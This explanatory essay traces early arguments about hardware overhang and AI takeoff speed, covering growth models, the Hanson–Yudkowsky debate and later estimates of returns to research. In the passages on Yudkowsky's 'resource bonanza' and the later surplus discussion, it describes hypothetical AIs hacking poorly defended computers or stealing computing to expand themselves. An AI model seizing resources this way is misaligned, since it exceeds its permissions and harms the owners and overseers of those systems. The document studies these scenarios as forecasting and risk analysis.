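# Early arguments for speeding up AI or hardware to avoid a hardware overhang, 2008 to 2016

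## What the argument says and where it came from

When someone develops the software for human-level AI, there may already be more computing power than one such AI needs. This surplus is called a hardware overhang. Human-level AI here means software that can do roughly the intellectual work a person can do. Between about 2008 and 2016, a handful of writers worked out why such a surplus might matter and what, if anything, to do about it. They included the researchers Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. One remedy they considered was reaching human-level AI sooner.

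Suppose a research group gets a program for general reasoning to work after decades of trying. The program needs one rack of machines to reason at about the speed of a person, and the group's data centre has five thousand racks. Copying software is quick, so within days the group can run five thousand artificial researchers, or a few hundred much faster ones. Now suppose the same program had been working twenty years earlier. If computing power per dollar doubles every eighteen months, the money spent on the data centre would have bought only enough hardware to run one copy at about half speed. People would have had years to get used to the program before hardware became cheap enough to run thousands of copies.

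The argument built on this picture runs as follows:

1. The computing power that a dollar buys keeps growing at a steady exponential rate.
2. The software for human-level AI may come late, well after the hardware to run it has become cheap.
3. If so, the first such AI arrives amid a large surplus of hardware, and whoever controls it can at once run many copies, or faster or bigger versions. AI then passes abruptly from human level to far beyond.
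4. An abrupt passage is more dangerous than a gradual one.
5. So it would be better if the gap between hardware and software were small when the software arrives.

The claims about growth, delay and surplus are predictions. The claim about danger expresses a preference for a slower transition, and someone could accept every prediction without sharing that preference. The last line only names a goal, so the list does not yet include a recommendation to speed up AI or hardware.

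If computing power per dollar doubles every *d* years, and the software for human-level AI is found *L* years after a given budget could first pay for the hardware to run one copy, the same budget will then pay for 2^(*L*/*d*) copies. With a doubling time of eighteen months, a fifteen-year delay gives about a thousand copies, and a thirty-year delay about a million. Slowing hardware progress (a longer *d*) or finding the software sooner (a shorter *L*) would reduce that number. Another option is to speed up a different route to human-level minds, such as brain emulation, so that the first of them appear while hardware is still scarce.

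In *Why early singularities are softer*, a blog post about a talk he had just given with Shulman, Sandberg (2010) raised each of these policies but expressed doubts. He asked who would want to slow Moore's law, and thought that removing the software limits was presumably very hard, or somebody would have done it already. Brain emulation was the only thing he thought people could certainly speed up. He feared an abrupt transition because most societies would be unprepared, there would be little time to make the AIs docile, and the advantage of moving first would tempt developers to compromise on safety.

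Speeding up hardware is not among these policies. Faster hardware progress shortens *d* and brings forward the day when one AI becomes affordable. If the software's arrival date stays fixed, both changes widen the gap. Anyone who argues for faster chips to avoid an overhang must also assume that better hardware would bring the software forward by enough to offset this widening.

### The concepts in the argument

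Moore's law is named after Gordon Moore, co-founder of the chip maker Intel. In 1965 he noted that the density of circuits on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he predicted that it would double every two years from then on. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, complained that nobody was clear about what the law meant. The doubling time had varied between one and two years, and people applied the law to density and speed interchangeably. He proposed defining it as exponential growth in computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar. That definition is the useful one here because an overhang depends on how many copies of an AI somebody can afford to run.

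Takeoff is the passage from human-level AI to AI far beyond human level. Writers call it hard or fast when it takes days to months, and soft or slow when it takes years or decades. An intelligence explosion is a takeoff driven by AI systems that improve AI systems. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good in the 1960s. Vinge (1993) quotes him at length in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Good imagined a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one still.

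Surplus hardware and self-improvement are separate reasons to expect a fast takeoff, though they can reinforce each other. Copying one AI ten thousand times requires no cleverness from the AI, and an AI could rewrite its own code on a machine with no room for a second copy. *Why We Need Friendly AI* (Muehlhauser and Bostrom, 2014) lists both as factors that could make the transition sudden.

A brain emulation is a computer model of a particular brain, built from a detailed scan, that behaves as the brain would. In a 2005 postscript to his 1998 paper, Bostrom called this "mind uploading" and added that an emulation on a fast computer would at first be functionally identical to the original brain but run much faster. The approach is attractive because its builders might not need a theory of intelligence, though they would need good scanners, enough neuroscience to turn a scan into a working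 model, and a great deal of computing power. The usual short name for an emulated person, "em", comes from the discussion under Hanson's *Emulations Go Foom* (2008), where he offered it as an alternative to "bot".

### The older hardware argument

The overhang argument grew out of an older, more hopeful one, which Shulman and Sandberg (2010) describe in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*. Its first premise is that exponential progress will deliver cheap processing power beyond that of the human brain within several decades. Its second is that once such power is cheap, people will probably develop the software for human-level AI within about two more decades. The conclusion is that human-level AI will probably exist before 2060. Shulman and Sandberg attribute versions of this argument to Ray Solomonoff, Vernor Vinge and Hans Moravec, who had quite different reasons for believing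 it.

Solomonoff (1985), a pioneer of the mathematical theory of inductive inference, guessed in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* that hardware with the power of a human brain then cost about ten million dollars, and that the price would halve about every four years. The software would begin with a general theory of problem solving, which he called the "most critical bottleneck." He thought this theory could be one to fifty years away, with two to twenty-five much more likely. Self-improving machines and machines that read English might follow within five or ten years, and a machine with human ability in science and mathematics a few years after that. He then allowed about ten years to build ten thousand duplicates, enough to match the world's computer scientists.

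From that point Solomonoff expected a runaway, which he modelled with two equations:

d*c*/d*t* = *Rx*  and  d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Ac*

Here *c* is the size of the computer-science community, people and machines together, set to 1 at the start; *x* is the computing power a dollar buys; *R* is the rate of spending on artificial researchers; and *A* is a constant chosen so that a community of fixed size doubles *x* every four years. More researchers make computing cheaper, and cheaper computing adds researchers, so *c* goes to infinity in a finite time. If each year's spending would buy a tenth of the human community's capacity at the starting prices, this takes about eleven years. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down, but he thought hundredfold growth over those years very likely.

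Solomonoff's scenario has no overhang, because someone has to build the ten thousand machines after the first one works. But an overhang is possible under his own price curve. If the general theory had taken the full fifty years, brain-scale hardware would by then have cost less than two thousand dollars per unit, and ten thousand units about seventeen million dollars. Assembling them would probably not have taken a decade.

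Moravec (1998), a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, observed in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* that AI programs tend to improve at the same pace as the computers available to researchers. A computer doing one million instructions per second (1 MIPS) could track a white line in a video image, and one doing 100 MIPS could follow a road. To estimate how much computing power would match the brain, he started with the retina, whose work engineers already knew how to imitate. The retina performs about a million detections of edges and motion ten times a second, and a robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each, which comes to 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it should take about 100 million MIPS.

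The supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of a hundred of that figure. Moravec thought this hardly mattered, because nobody would use a twenty-million-dollar machine to imitate one person when millions of people were available for less. He thought the important point would come when the hardware cost about a thousand dollars, which he expected in the 2020s. On this view, cheap computing soon leads to the software, so a hardware surplus has little time to build up.

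Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, also extrapolated from hardware. He wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. But he also expected the software to be tricky, with many false starts, and concluded that self-aware machines would probably not arrive until hardware was substantially more powerful than the brain. He thus stated the central premise of the overhang argument fifteen years before the 2008 posts, but did not build on it. He expected a very fast transition, perhaps a matter of days or months, but derived the speed from Good's runaway rather than from the spare hardware.

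Bostrom's 1998 version is the most carefully quantified. He multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and about 5 bits a signal to get an upper estimate for the brain of roughly 10¹⁷ operations per second. Moravec's retina method gave a lower estimate of 10¹⁴. If Moore's law held, the best supercomputers would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper between 2015 and 2024. Bostrom relied on neuroscience for the software. He thought it might reveal the brain's basic learning methods in about fifteen years, though he called this estimate "a wild guess". He also blamed weak hardware for AI's stagnation in the 1970s and 1980s, which made it natural to expect that better hardware would end it.

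Bostrom later added postscripts to the paper. In 2005 he reported that an IBM supercomputer had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, past Moravec's estimate, and that there seemed to have been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. By 2008 he gave less than a 50% probability to superintelligence by 2033. This was thin evidence that software was lagging, since the machine was still far short of the upper estimate and was the kind of rare, costly computer Moravec had already set aside. But it shows how the older argument turns into the newer one. Someone who still expects brain-scale computing to become cheap, but doubts that the software will follow promptly, will conclude that every year of delay adds to the hardware surplus.

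### Differential technological development

The policy half of the argument goes back to *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002), a survey of dangers that could destroy humanity or permanently cripple its future. Bostrom was pessimistic about bans. He argued that if a technology is feasible and has large commercial potential, people will probably develop it whatever the law, and that for some technologies a single breach would be fatal. But he thought people could influence how fast different technologies develop, and perhaps the order in which they arrive. He therefore proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up helpful ones, above all those that protect people against other technologies. In biotechnology, that would mean promoting vaccines and sensors while delaying biological weapons.

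The principle concerns the order in which technologies arrive, so it can favour speeding up a dangerous one. Bostrom applied it this way to superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. He wrote that humanity would have to face the dangers of superintelligence eventually, and that having it early could help with other risks, for instance by shortening the period in which dangerous self-replicating nanomachines exist without defences against them. Nanotechnology, if it came first, would do little to make superintelligence safer. He allowed one main exception. If it matters that superintelligence comes from uploaded human minds and not from AI, then nanotechnology might be worth having early because it would greatly help uploading.

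This argument for earlier AI does not depend on surplus hardware, though it is easily confused with the overhang argument. The two can even conflict. The same paper lists information technology among the things worth pursuing as vigorously as possible, because it makes people smarter individually and collectively. Someone worried about an overhang has a reason to hesitate over that recommendation, at least where information technology means faster computers.

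### The texts of 2008 to 2016 and the word "overhang"

The main texts, in order, are these:

- 2008: *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*, by Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist, and Bostrom, a philosopher, both at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. It sets out what emulating a brain would require.
- November 2008: *Emulations Go Foom*, by Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, who expected emulations to speed up the whole economy without handing any one team a decisive lead. Shulman, a researcher associated with the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small Californian nonprofit, answered on 22 November with *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, in which a large stock of computers turns software improvements into an explosion.
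- December 2008: Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff*, a blog post from the same debate. Yudkowsky was a co-founder of the Singularity Institute and Hanson's main opponent.
- October 2010: Shulman and Sandberg's conference paper, which argues that a late software breakthrough would bring a more abrupt takeoff than an early one.
- Spring 2014: Muehlhauser and Bostrom's article for *Think*, a philosophy magazine. Luke Muehlhauser then directed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as the Singularity Institute had renamed itself.
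- 2014: Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which comes down tentatively against faster hardware.
- 2016: Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, a forecast of a society of emulated people.

It is unclear who coined "hardware overhang". Yudkowsky used the phrase in December 2008 without defining it, and called his own example "a subtler sort" of overhang, as if readers already knew of a plainer sort. Processors at the time ran at two billion cycles a second, while neurons fire perhaps a hundred times a second, and he suspected that a well-designed program on a midsize cluster could think much faster than a person even with less total computing power than a brain. If that is right, an overhang can exist before hardware reaches the totals that Moravec and Bostrom calculated, and their dates are little help in estimating when one begins.

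By 2010 "hardware overhang" had its simpler sense. Sandberg applied it to hardware that had kept improving past "human equivalence" while the software was missing, so that many copies could run immediately once the software arrived. Muehlhauser and Bostrom called the same thing "computing overhang" and imagined AIs spreading across the available machines until they outnumbered people. They posed which technologies raise or lower the risk as a question for research, and did not recommend faster AI.

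*Hardware overhang* (2018), a reference page from the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, formally defines the term as a situation in which people can divert large quantities of computing hardware to powerful AI systems as soon as the software exists. This requires the hardware's owners to be able and willing to switch it to a new use, a condition the earlier writers mostly took for granted. AI Impacts also describes the opposite case, in which the software comes before the hardware to run it is cheap, and the first powerful AIs are expensive and therefore remain rare.

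## How surplus hardware could make a takeoff faster

Spare computers make a takeoff faster only if people or an AI use them well, to run more copies of the AI, run copies faster or build a larger mind. Hardware that runs a thousand copies at human speed can instead run ten copies at a hundred times human speed, as long as the work of one mind divides well across machines.

Yudkowsky seems to have expected the most from larger minds. In *Hard Takeoff*, a post of 2 December 2008 collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013), he noted that a human brain has about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's, and that nobody would think of replacing one person with four chimpanzees. Similarly, he thought a thousand scientists who had between them read every paper in a field could not match one who had read them all and could connect their contents directly. People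 tackle big problems by adding more people because they cannot enlarge a brain, whereas an AI's owner might be able to add more AIs or enlarge one.

Yudkowsky used evolution as evidence that larger minds benefit from the extra hardware. The human brain is about three times as large as that of a typical primate of human size, and the prefrontal cortex is six times as large. He inferred that extra processing power had not brought steeply diminishing returns on the way to human intelligence, at least while natural selection was also improving the brain's "software". He admitted that the analogy was shaky, since human abilities might come from better wiring and owe very little to raw power. He added that hominid brains took about five million years to grow fivefold, while a successful AI might spread onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes. But selection had those five million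 years to adapt the software to the larger brain, and an AI that has just moved onto new machines still needs to adapt its own software, though it may do so much faster.

### Yudkowsky's resource bonanza

To show how hardware alone might change an AI's course, Yudkowsky imagined an AI that runs on a thousand processors and improves itself so slowly that its planned changes will take another fifty years. The AI then finds flaws in the code of operating systems and routers, and uses them to take over poorly defended computers on the internet. Or it finds a service with almost unlimited demand, and rents machines with part of the income. Yudkowsky called such an event a "resource bonanza", which the AI could bring about without any new idea about intelligence.

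How much the AI gains from more hardware depends on its program. Yudkowsky expected nothing from Cyc, a long-running attempt to build AI from hand-written facts and rules, even on a computer the size of the Moon. He used chess to illustrate a range of possibilities. Programs like Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, search through possible moves by brute force and usually need exponentially more computing power for each equal step up in strength. People seem to improve in roughly equal steps for equal amounts of study. He suggested that an AI between these two cases might get only a tenfold speed-up from 10,000 times the computing power.

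On those figures, the speed-up grows as the fourth root of the hardware, and the programme of improvements takes five years instead of fifty. To argue for a takeoff in days, Yudkowsky relied on feedback. Every later improvement to the code would run on 10,000 times as much hardware and so, he argued, would produce more further improvements than before. He compared the AI to a pile of uranium. Each atom behaves the same way in a pile of any size, but in a larger pile a neutron passes more atoms before it escapes and is more likely to split one. Past a critical size, the chain reaction grows instead of dying out. The comparison works only if self-improvement also has some loss, like the escape of neutrons, that extra hardware reduces, and Yudkowsky did not say what that loss would be.

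Yudkowsky treated the gap in speed between processors and neurons as a separate kind of overhang. Neuroscientists have a rule of thumb that anything the brain does in real time must take fewer than a hundred consecutive steps. The brain compensates by doing a vast number of things at once. Yudkowsky suspected that most of this parallel activity was looking up stored answers, which a faster machine would not need to do. In a comment on another post, he guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind of roughly human ability, but said he had no real numbers behind the guess.

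A processor's clock runs twenty million times faster than a neuron, but a brain has about a hundred billion neurons working at once. A single processor that updated one neuron per cycle would therefore run a brain about five thousand times slower than real time. If most of the brain's parallel work is necessary, a processor would lose its speed advantage by doing that work one piece at a time. But if most of it is a workaround for slow neurons, the first good program could think at computer speed as soon as it was switched on, without seizing or renting more hardware.

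### Shulman's equation

Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could predict the course of a takeoff mathematically, because real progress would include too many jumps and bottlenecks. Ten days earlier, in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, Shulman had nevertheless set out a small model. It describes a project that uses its own brain emulations as researchers to make emulations cheaper, and it fits any AI that works on its own design. There are three quantities:

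- *s*, the stock of knowledge, is the number of researcher-years that people and emulations have so far spent on improving the design.
- *h* is the amount of hardware the project has.
- *e*, the efficiency, is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run.

The project therefore has *h* × *e* emulated researchers, and each adds one researcher-year of knowledge per year:

d*s*/d*t* = *h* · *e*(*s*)

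Efficiency, *e*, depends on *s* because past research makes emulations cheaper to run. Better software lets the same machines run more emulated researchers, who improve the software further. Shulman treated hardware, *h*, as fixed in the short run. He wrote that steady doubling would require *e* to be a very specific function of *s*, different for each value of *h*. Self-improvement would become extremely slow with much less hardware, and would explode immediately with ten times more.

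Shulman gave no numbers, so the ones here are only illustrative. Suppose that people and emulations have put 10,000 researcher-years into the design and that the project can run 1,000 emulated researchers. Suppose also that efficiency grows as the square root of accumulated research, so that after four times as much research, the same hardware can run twice as many emulations. Accumulated research then takes 8.3 years to double for the first time. If the project suddenly gets a thousand times as much hardware, the first doubling takes three days. In both cases, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before, because the research needed for each doubling grows faster than the workforce.

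Other assumptions about *e* give different patterns:

| Efficiency grows as | First doubling of *s* | First doubling with 1,000 times the hardware | Each later doubling takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *s*^0.5 | 8.3 years | 3.0 days | 1.4 times as long |
| *s* | 6.9 years | 2.5 days | the same time |
| *s*^1.5 | 5.9 years | 2.1 days | 0.7 times as long |

When efficiency grows as *s*^1.5, the doublings shorten so quickly that *s* becomes infinite after twenty years on the original hardware, or after about a week with the extra hardware. As with Solomonoff's equations, the infinity shows only that the model has stopped applying. In the square-root case, *s* never becomes infinite, however much hardware the project has. In Shulman's equation, a fixed amount of hardware affects how long the doublings take, but whether they get shorter or longer depends on the returns to research, meaning how much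 efficiency each further round of work adds.

Shulman's claim about steady doubling is therefore only partly right. For knowledge to double every *T* years, efficiency must equal (ln 2 / *hT*) · *s*, so for a fixed *T* the required function does change with *h*, as Shulman wrote. But knowledge doubles at a steady rate on any amount of hardware whenever efficiency is proportional to *s*. Ten times the hardware makes each doubling take a tenth as long, and the equation has no threshold between slow and explosive growth.

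Shulman expected surplus hardware to make a takeoff faster because each software improvement adds little research power when the hardware base is small, so diminishing returns may cancel it out. The improvement does add less in absolute numbers when the base is small. A 10% gain in efficiency adds 100 researchers to a workforce of 1,000 and 100,000 to a workforce of a million. But the gain is 10% in both cases, and the larger workforce also reaches the harder problems sooner.

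Shulman's equation with *h* held fixed does not produce a real threshold, but any of three added assumptions could justify his conclusion. The first is that knowledge goes out of date, for instance when new chips make old shortcuts useless. The project would then need enough hardware to learn faster than its knowledge became obsolete, much as a uranium pile must be large enough to make up for escaping neutrons. The second is that more hardware allows a larger mind that does better research, which would change the function *e* itself. Yudkowsky expected a jump of this sort when an AI became able to do AI theory as human researchers do it. The third is that the project keeps buying hardware with its earnings, so that *h* rises along with *s*.

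Still, speeding up the process with surplus hardware can make the transition abrupt for humans, even without an intelligence explosion. In the square-root case, ten doublings of knowledge cut the computing power needed to run an emulation by a factor of 32. That takes 620 years on the original hardware and about seven and a half months on a thousand times as much. Growth slows throughout in both cases, but a government that needs two years to pass a law would experience the second as a hard takeoff.

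Shulman also suggested how a project could get its thousandfold increase. He thought a government would probably seize the technology if it learned of it, and could then devote much of the nation's server capacity to it. A private firm left alone could have its emulations write music, games and books, sell them online without saying who had made them, and spend the profits on computing. Or it could secretly approach a few dozen billionaires and chief executives who controlled server farms. A reader of *[SEQ RERUN] Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, a 2012 repost of the piece, objected that it was out of date to assume a fixed stock of machines, since anyone could now rent as many computing cycles as they could afford. In that case, a surplus would appear as a low rental price rather than as idle machines, and the project's hardware would grow with its budget. A small customer could rent without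 raising the price, but a project that wanted a large share of the world's servers would have to outbid everyone already using them.

### The argument between Hanson and Shulman

Hanson did not dispute the equation. In *Emulations Go Foom* he had already given reasons to think that efficiency would level off and that no single project would keep the benefits to itself.

Hanson expected the first emulations to be wasteful, so developers could easily cut their cost by several factors of ten. Further savings would be harder to find and would come mostly from many small improvements. In that case, surplus hardware would produce a burst of progress followed by a slower climb. Yudkowsky, who otherwise sided with Shulman, doubted even the burst. He did not see how anybody could make an emulation a thousand times cheaper without understanding how it worked, and he thought anyone who did understand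 it could also upgrade the emulated minds. Hanson answered that he was measuring savings relative to a first emulation that would probably be far more detailed than necessary.

Shulman responded to the idea that progress would become hard by asking how hard. He imagined a researcher who could study for what felt like a hundred years in eight hours, then split into a million copies, each running a thousand times faster than a person, and he asked whether that would really not be enough to design a superhuman AI within a month. The question is fair, but answering it requires some estimate of how quickly the returns fall. Hanson generally thought that useful tools depend on thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users. His example was Douglas Engelbart, who set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. The team demonstrated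 the mouse and video conferencing in 1968, lost most of its funding a few years later, and never became radically more productive than other teams.

Hanson also expected close competition. He could not imagine many ways to emulate a brain, so he thought rivals could copy whichever one worked, and he expected news of a success to attract enormous investment. He thought the leader could hardly be much more than a year ahead. Shulman answered that organisations often keep technical secrets for months or longer. He mentioned Google, the hedge fund Renaissance and the Manhattan Project, which kept its secrets from Nazi Germany much better than from the Soviet Union.

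A one-year lead could be very large if progress is fast. In the square-root example with a thousand times the hardware, a project's emulations come to need about one-fiftieth as much hardware to run within its first year. A rival starting from scratch a year later would face a workforce many times larger than its own on the same number of machines. But if the leader's discoveries leak within weeks, the rival effectively shares the same *s*, and the leader is only those few weeks ahead. This part of the dispute therefore depends more on how soon discoveries leak than on how fast the leader makes them.

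Shulman had pointed out that once running an emulation costs less than a human engineer's wage, a project can expand its research staff more cheaply by running copies than by hiring. Hanson called this a basic economic confusion. He argued that the true cost of using an emulated engineer in-house is what someone else would have paid to rent it, because the project gives up that income. Yudkowsky insisted that the leading project would get its researchers wholesale. Hanson replied that if buying wholesale from oneself were such an advantage, firms would merge into huge cooperatives, whereas conglomerates tend to be less efficient than smaller firms.

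Hanson was right about the price, but the project would still have the main advantage Shulman described, which is the number of specialists it could create. No firm can hire a million specialists trained in a particular emulation design, because they do not exist, but the project can make them in an afternoon if it has the hardware. It also could not rent out a million similar engineers at the old wage, because so many would push the wage down and reduce the income it gives up by keeping them. Shulman added that selling emulations early would risk losing control of the design. A firm interested only in profit might therefore do better to wait and improve its product in private.

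The economist James Miller objected that a rival with a worse design but good long-term prospects could borrow whatever it needed, so the leader would gain no financial edge from its earnings. Shulman agreed that this would be true if lenders expected to be repaid. He doubted that they would, because courts might be unable to make a successful borrower pay.

Shulman and Hanson also disagreed about whether copies of scanned people would work together. Shulman imagined a project that scanned a few loyal experts, filled its servers with copies of them, and restored earlier versions whenever the copies' values began to drift. This would produce a workforce of millions with the same aims. Hanson pointed out that twins fight and ideologues split into factions, and he expected commercial projects to choose people more for sanity and high wages than for loyalty. Neither had much evidence, since nobody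 has ever managed a million copies of one person.

### Bostrom's formula and the surplus that may already be spent

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom put the speed of a takeoff into a single formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into making the system smarter, adjusted for how skilful that effort is. Recalcitrance is how hard it is to make the system smarter. If an AI does most of the work on itself, its optimization power rises as it improves. If recalcitrance is constant and optimization power is proportional to the system's intelligence, that intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises faster than optimization power, growth slows. Bostrom used "crossover" for the point after which the system contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does.

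Spare hardware affects both halves of the formula. It lowers recalcitrance, because developers can improve the system for a while just by adding machines, and it raises optimization power, because those machines can run more AI researchers. In this respect Bostrom's formula covers more than Shulman's equation, but it is also vaguer. Intelligence has no agreed unit, and there is no particular reason for the relation to be simple division, since many other functions also rise with effort and fall with difficulty. The formula is useful for sorting arguments but can't be used to calculate a date.

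Some early readers of the book doubted that surplus hardware would matter much. They pointed out that a surplus is a one-off gain, and that once the AI is using all the available machines, further growth has to come from somewhere else. The surplus may also be used up before human-level AI arrives. Developers whose software is not quite good enough have good reason to compensate with cheap computing, so the first human-level AI will probably already be running on a great deal of it. Miller described such a case in 2008. He thought that once emulation became barely possible, rich people and firms would pay for the first emulation at a loss, for the prestige. It would run on hardware worth billions of dollars and might think at a tenth of human speed.

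The gain does seem to be one-off, which fits Shulman's equation, where a single increase in hardware speeds up the clock once. It is less certain that the gain will already have been used up. An AI may be unable to use extra hardware well until it crosses some threshold of ability, which could preserve the surplus, but the threshold would then need explaining. An AI that reaches human level may also be able to earn or steal computing that its developers could never have afforded.

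A simpler reason is that training an AI usually takes vastly more computing than running one copy of it. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, put the computing that a person's brain does in a lifetime of learning at about 10²⁴ operations. It supposed that the first AI able to take over AI research would need 10²⁸ operations of training and would then run about as efficiently as a human expert. Spread over thirty years, the brain's 10²⁴ operations come to roughly 10¹⁵ a second. If the training run lasts four months, its hardware must perform about 10²¹ operations a second, so developers who had used every machine they owned for training could run a million copies at human speed once it finished.

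### Estimates of the returns to research

People writing in 2008 had no measurement of how quickly AI research runs into diminishing returns. By 2025 researchers had a few, and Eth and Davidson (2025) used them in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* to ask whether AI that improves AI software could keep accelerating without new hardware. They concluded that it could, although they considered two obstacles: training a new system from scratch takes months, and testing new algorithms often takes a lot of computing. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, distinguished this software loop from two hardware loops, in which AI designs better chips or helps produce more of them.

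Forethought summarised the returns to research in one number, *r*, which is how many times the software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Software has doubled once when the same hardware can run twice as many copies of it, or when it has improved in some equally useful way. In Shulman's notation, *r* is the exponent of *s* in the efficiency function, so *r* is 0.5 in the square-root example and 1.5 in the runaway example. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below 1.

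The best measurement that Forethought had came from computer vision, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for every doubling of the research population. Several adjustments followed:

| Reason for the adjustment | *r* afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate from computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also allows more capable AI | 2.8 |
| Improvements made after training also count | 4 |
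| Computing for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger hardware on which to find new algorithms | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

Forethought's median was 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, and it put the chance that progress would accelerate at about 60%. The final figure is close to the measured one only because large corrections in opposite directions nearly cancelled. Leaving out either of the first two corrections would put the answer below 1. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, reviewed the statistical methods for measuring returns of this kind, in software and elsewhere, and warned that several obstacles still required empirical work. The data do not show whether the answer is above or below 1.

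Two of the corrections bear directly on a hardware surplus. Forethought lowered *r* from 4 to 1.7 because it assumed that the supply of computing would stop growing. If the first automated researchers had a large stock of unused hardware, they could run more experiments and test algorithms at scales nobody had tried, so some of the reduction would presumably not apply until they had used up the surplus. This is a better reason than Shulman's for thinking that spare hardware could affect whether growth accelerates, as well as its overall speed.

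Forethought also allowed for the fact that researchers working in parallel get in each other's way, which Shulman's equation ignores. A parameter *p* measures how much faster progress becomes when the amount of parallel research doubles. Each doubling of software then takes

2^(*p*(1/*r* − 1))

times as long as the one before. Setting *p* to 1 gives Shulman's model. Forethought's median for *p* was 0.3, partly because of crowding and partly because experiments need computing as well as thought. With *r* at 1.2, each doubling takes about 3% less time than the last. If *r* stayed there, the software would have to double twenty times, becoming a million times better, before the doubling time fell by half.

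In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky argued that self-improvement would either fizzle out or explode, and that a smooth, gradual takeoff would require a law of diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. He called this a "keyhole". Steady exponential growth requires *r* to be exactly 1, but when *p* is small, growth looks almost steady over a wide range of values around 1, so the keyhole is a good deal wider than he supposed.

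Near-steady growth can still be very fast if it starts at a high rate. Forethought imagined replacing each human researcher with thirty equally capable AIs, each thinking thirty times as fast, for 900 times as much research labour. In its simple economic model, having thirty times as many researchers made software progress 2.8 times faster, and making every researcher think thirty times faster made it 5.5 times faster. Together, the two changes made progress about 15 times faster. Spare hardware therefore speeds up progress more by making each AI think faster than by running more copies, if the program can use it that way. After considering surveys and other methods, Forethought chose a median initial speed-up of 8, with a range from 2 to 32. If software had been doubling every three months, an eightfold speed-up would make it double about every eleven days.

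Forethought assumed that *r* would fall as software neared its limits, which it placed six to sixteen orders of magnitude away. This puts a rate on Hanson's point about easy gains. At the median values, progress accelerates slightly and then begins to slow after a few orders of magnitude. Forethought estimated about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would compress at least three years of overall AI progress into one year or less, and about a 20% chance that they would compress at least ten. It described these forecasts as more conservative than those of Bostrom, who had found transitions of days or weeks plausible. It also assumed that computing power stayed fixed, so additional hardware would make progress faster than it forecast.

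All of these estimates assume that more thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers the case where it cannot. Economists often model production with a formula in which labour and capital can replace each other only up to a point. If AI research resembles American manufacturing in this respect, even an unlimited number of superhuman researchers could speed up software progress only about sixfold while the computing power for experiments stayed fixed. Estimates from across the economy imply limits of roughly 2 to 100 times.

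Forethought considered most of these ceilings too low. Economists usually study small changes in the number of workers over short periods, so their figures don't capture the effect of workers becoming smarter or thinking faster. More efficient algorithms also allow more experiments on the same machines. Even so, Forethought saw only a 10–40% chance of a software explosion large enough to match a 100,000-fold increase in training compute in under a year without new hardware.

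A hardware surplus matters more if experiments are the bottleneck. In the economists' formula, the maximum speed rises in proportion to the computing available, so ten times as much hardware for experiments raises it tenfold. A group that already has plenty of researchers would then gain more from running more experiments than from running more copies.

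## Why a late software breakthrough would be more abrupt

The size of a hardware surplus depends on when the software arrives. On 6 October 2010, at a conference on computing and philosophy in Munich, Shulman and Sandberg argued that an early takeoff would be slower and more predictable than a late one. Sandberg explained why the next day in *Why early singularities are softer*. His reasoning depends on whether AI is hardware-limited, meaning that researchers know or nearly know the software and are waiting for computing power they can afford, or software-limited, meaning that they have ample computing power and are waiting for ideas.

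### From cheap hardware to human-level AI

The talk began with the older hardware argument of Moravec and Solomonoff. In Sandberg's version, Moore's law leads to cheap processors of human capacity by about 2040, these lead to human-level AI within another thirty years, and an intelligence explosion follows by 2070. The abstract of Shulman and Sandberg's paper puts human-level AI earlier, before 2060, and leaves out the explosion. The difference hardly matters to their own argument, which depends on the order in which hardware and software arrive rather than on the dates.

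Sandberg thought the hardware premise pretty plausible, and was amazed at how optimistic the semiconductor industry's latest roadmap was. He called the step from human-level AI to an intelligence explosion moderately plausible, since people can copy a skilled AI and run it fast, and humans did not evolve to do AI research. The weak point was the step from cheap hardware to working software, because people can have a powerful computer without knowing how to make it think. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and the philosopher David Chalmers had all questioned that step.

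Much of the talk was therefore about how far better hardware had improved AI. Sandberg reported that the link existed but was weak in many fields. Faster machines had helped with chess, text processing, computer vision and the automated evolution of new algorithms. They had also made larger datasets usable, and the growth of the computer industry had drawn more clever people into computer science. But better software had often produced bigger jumps. Since 1970 hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, and Sandberg saw no equally radical improvement in machine intelligence.

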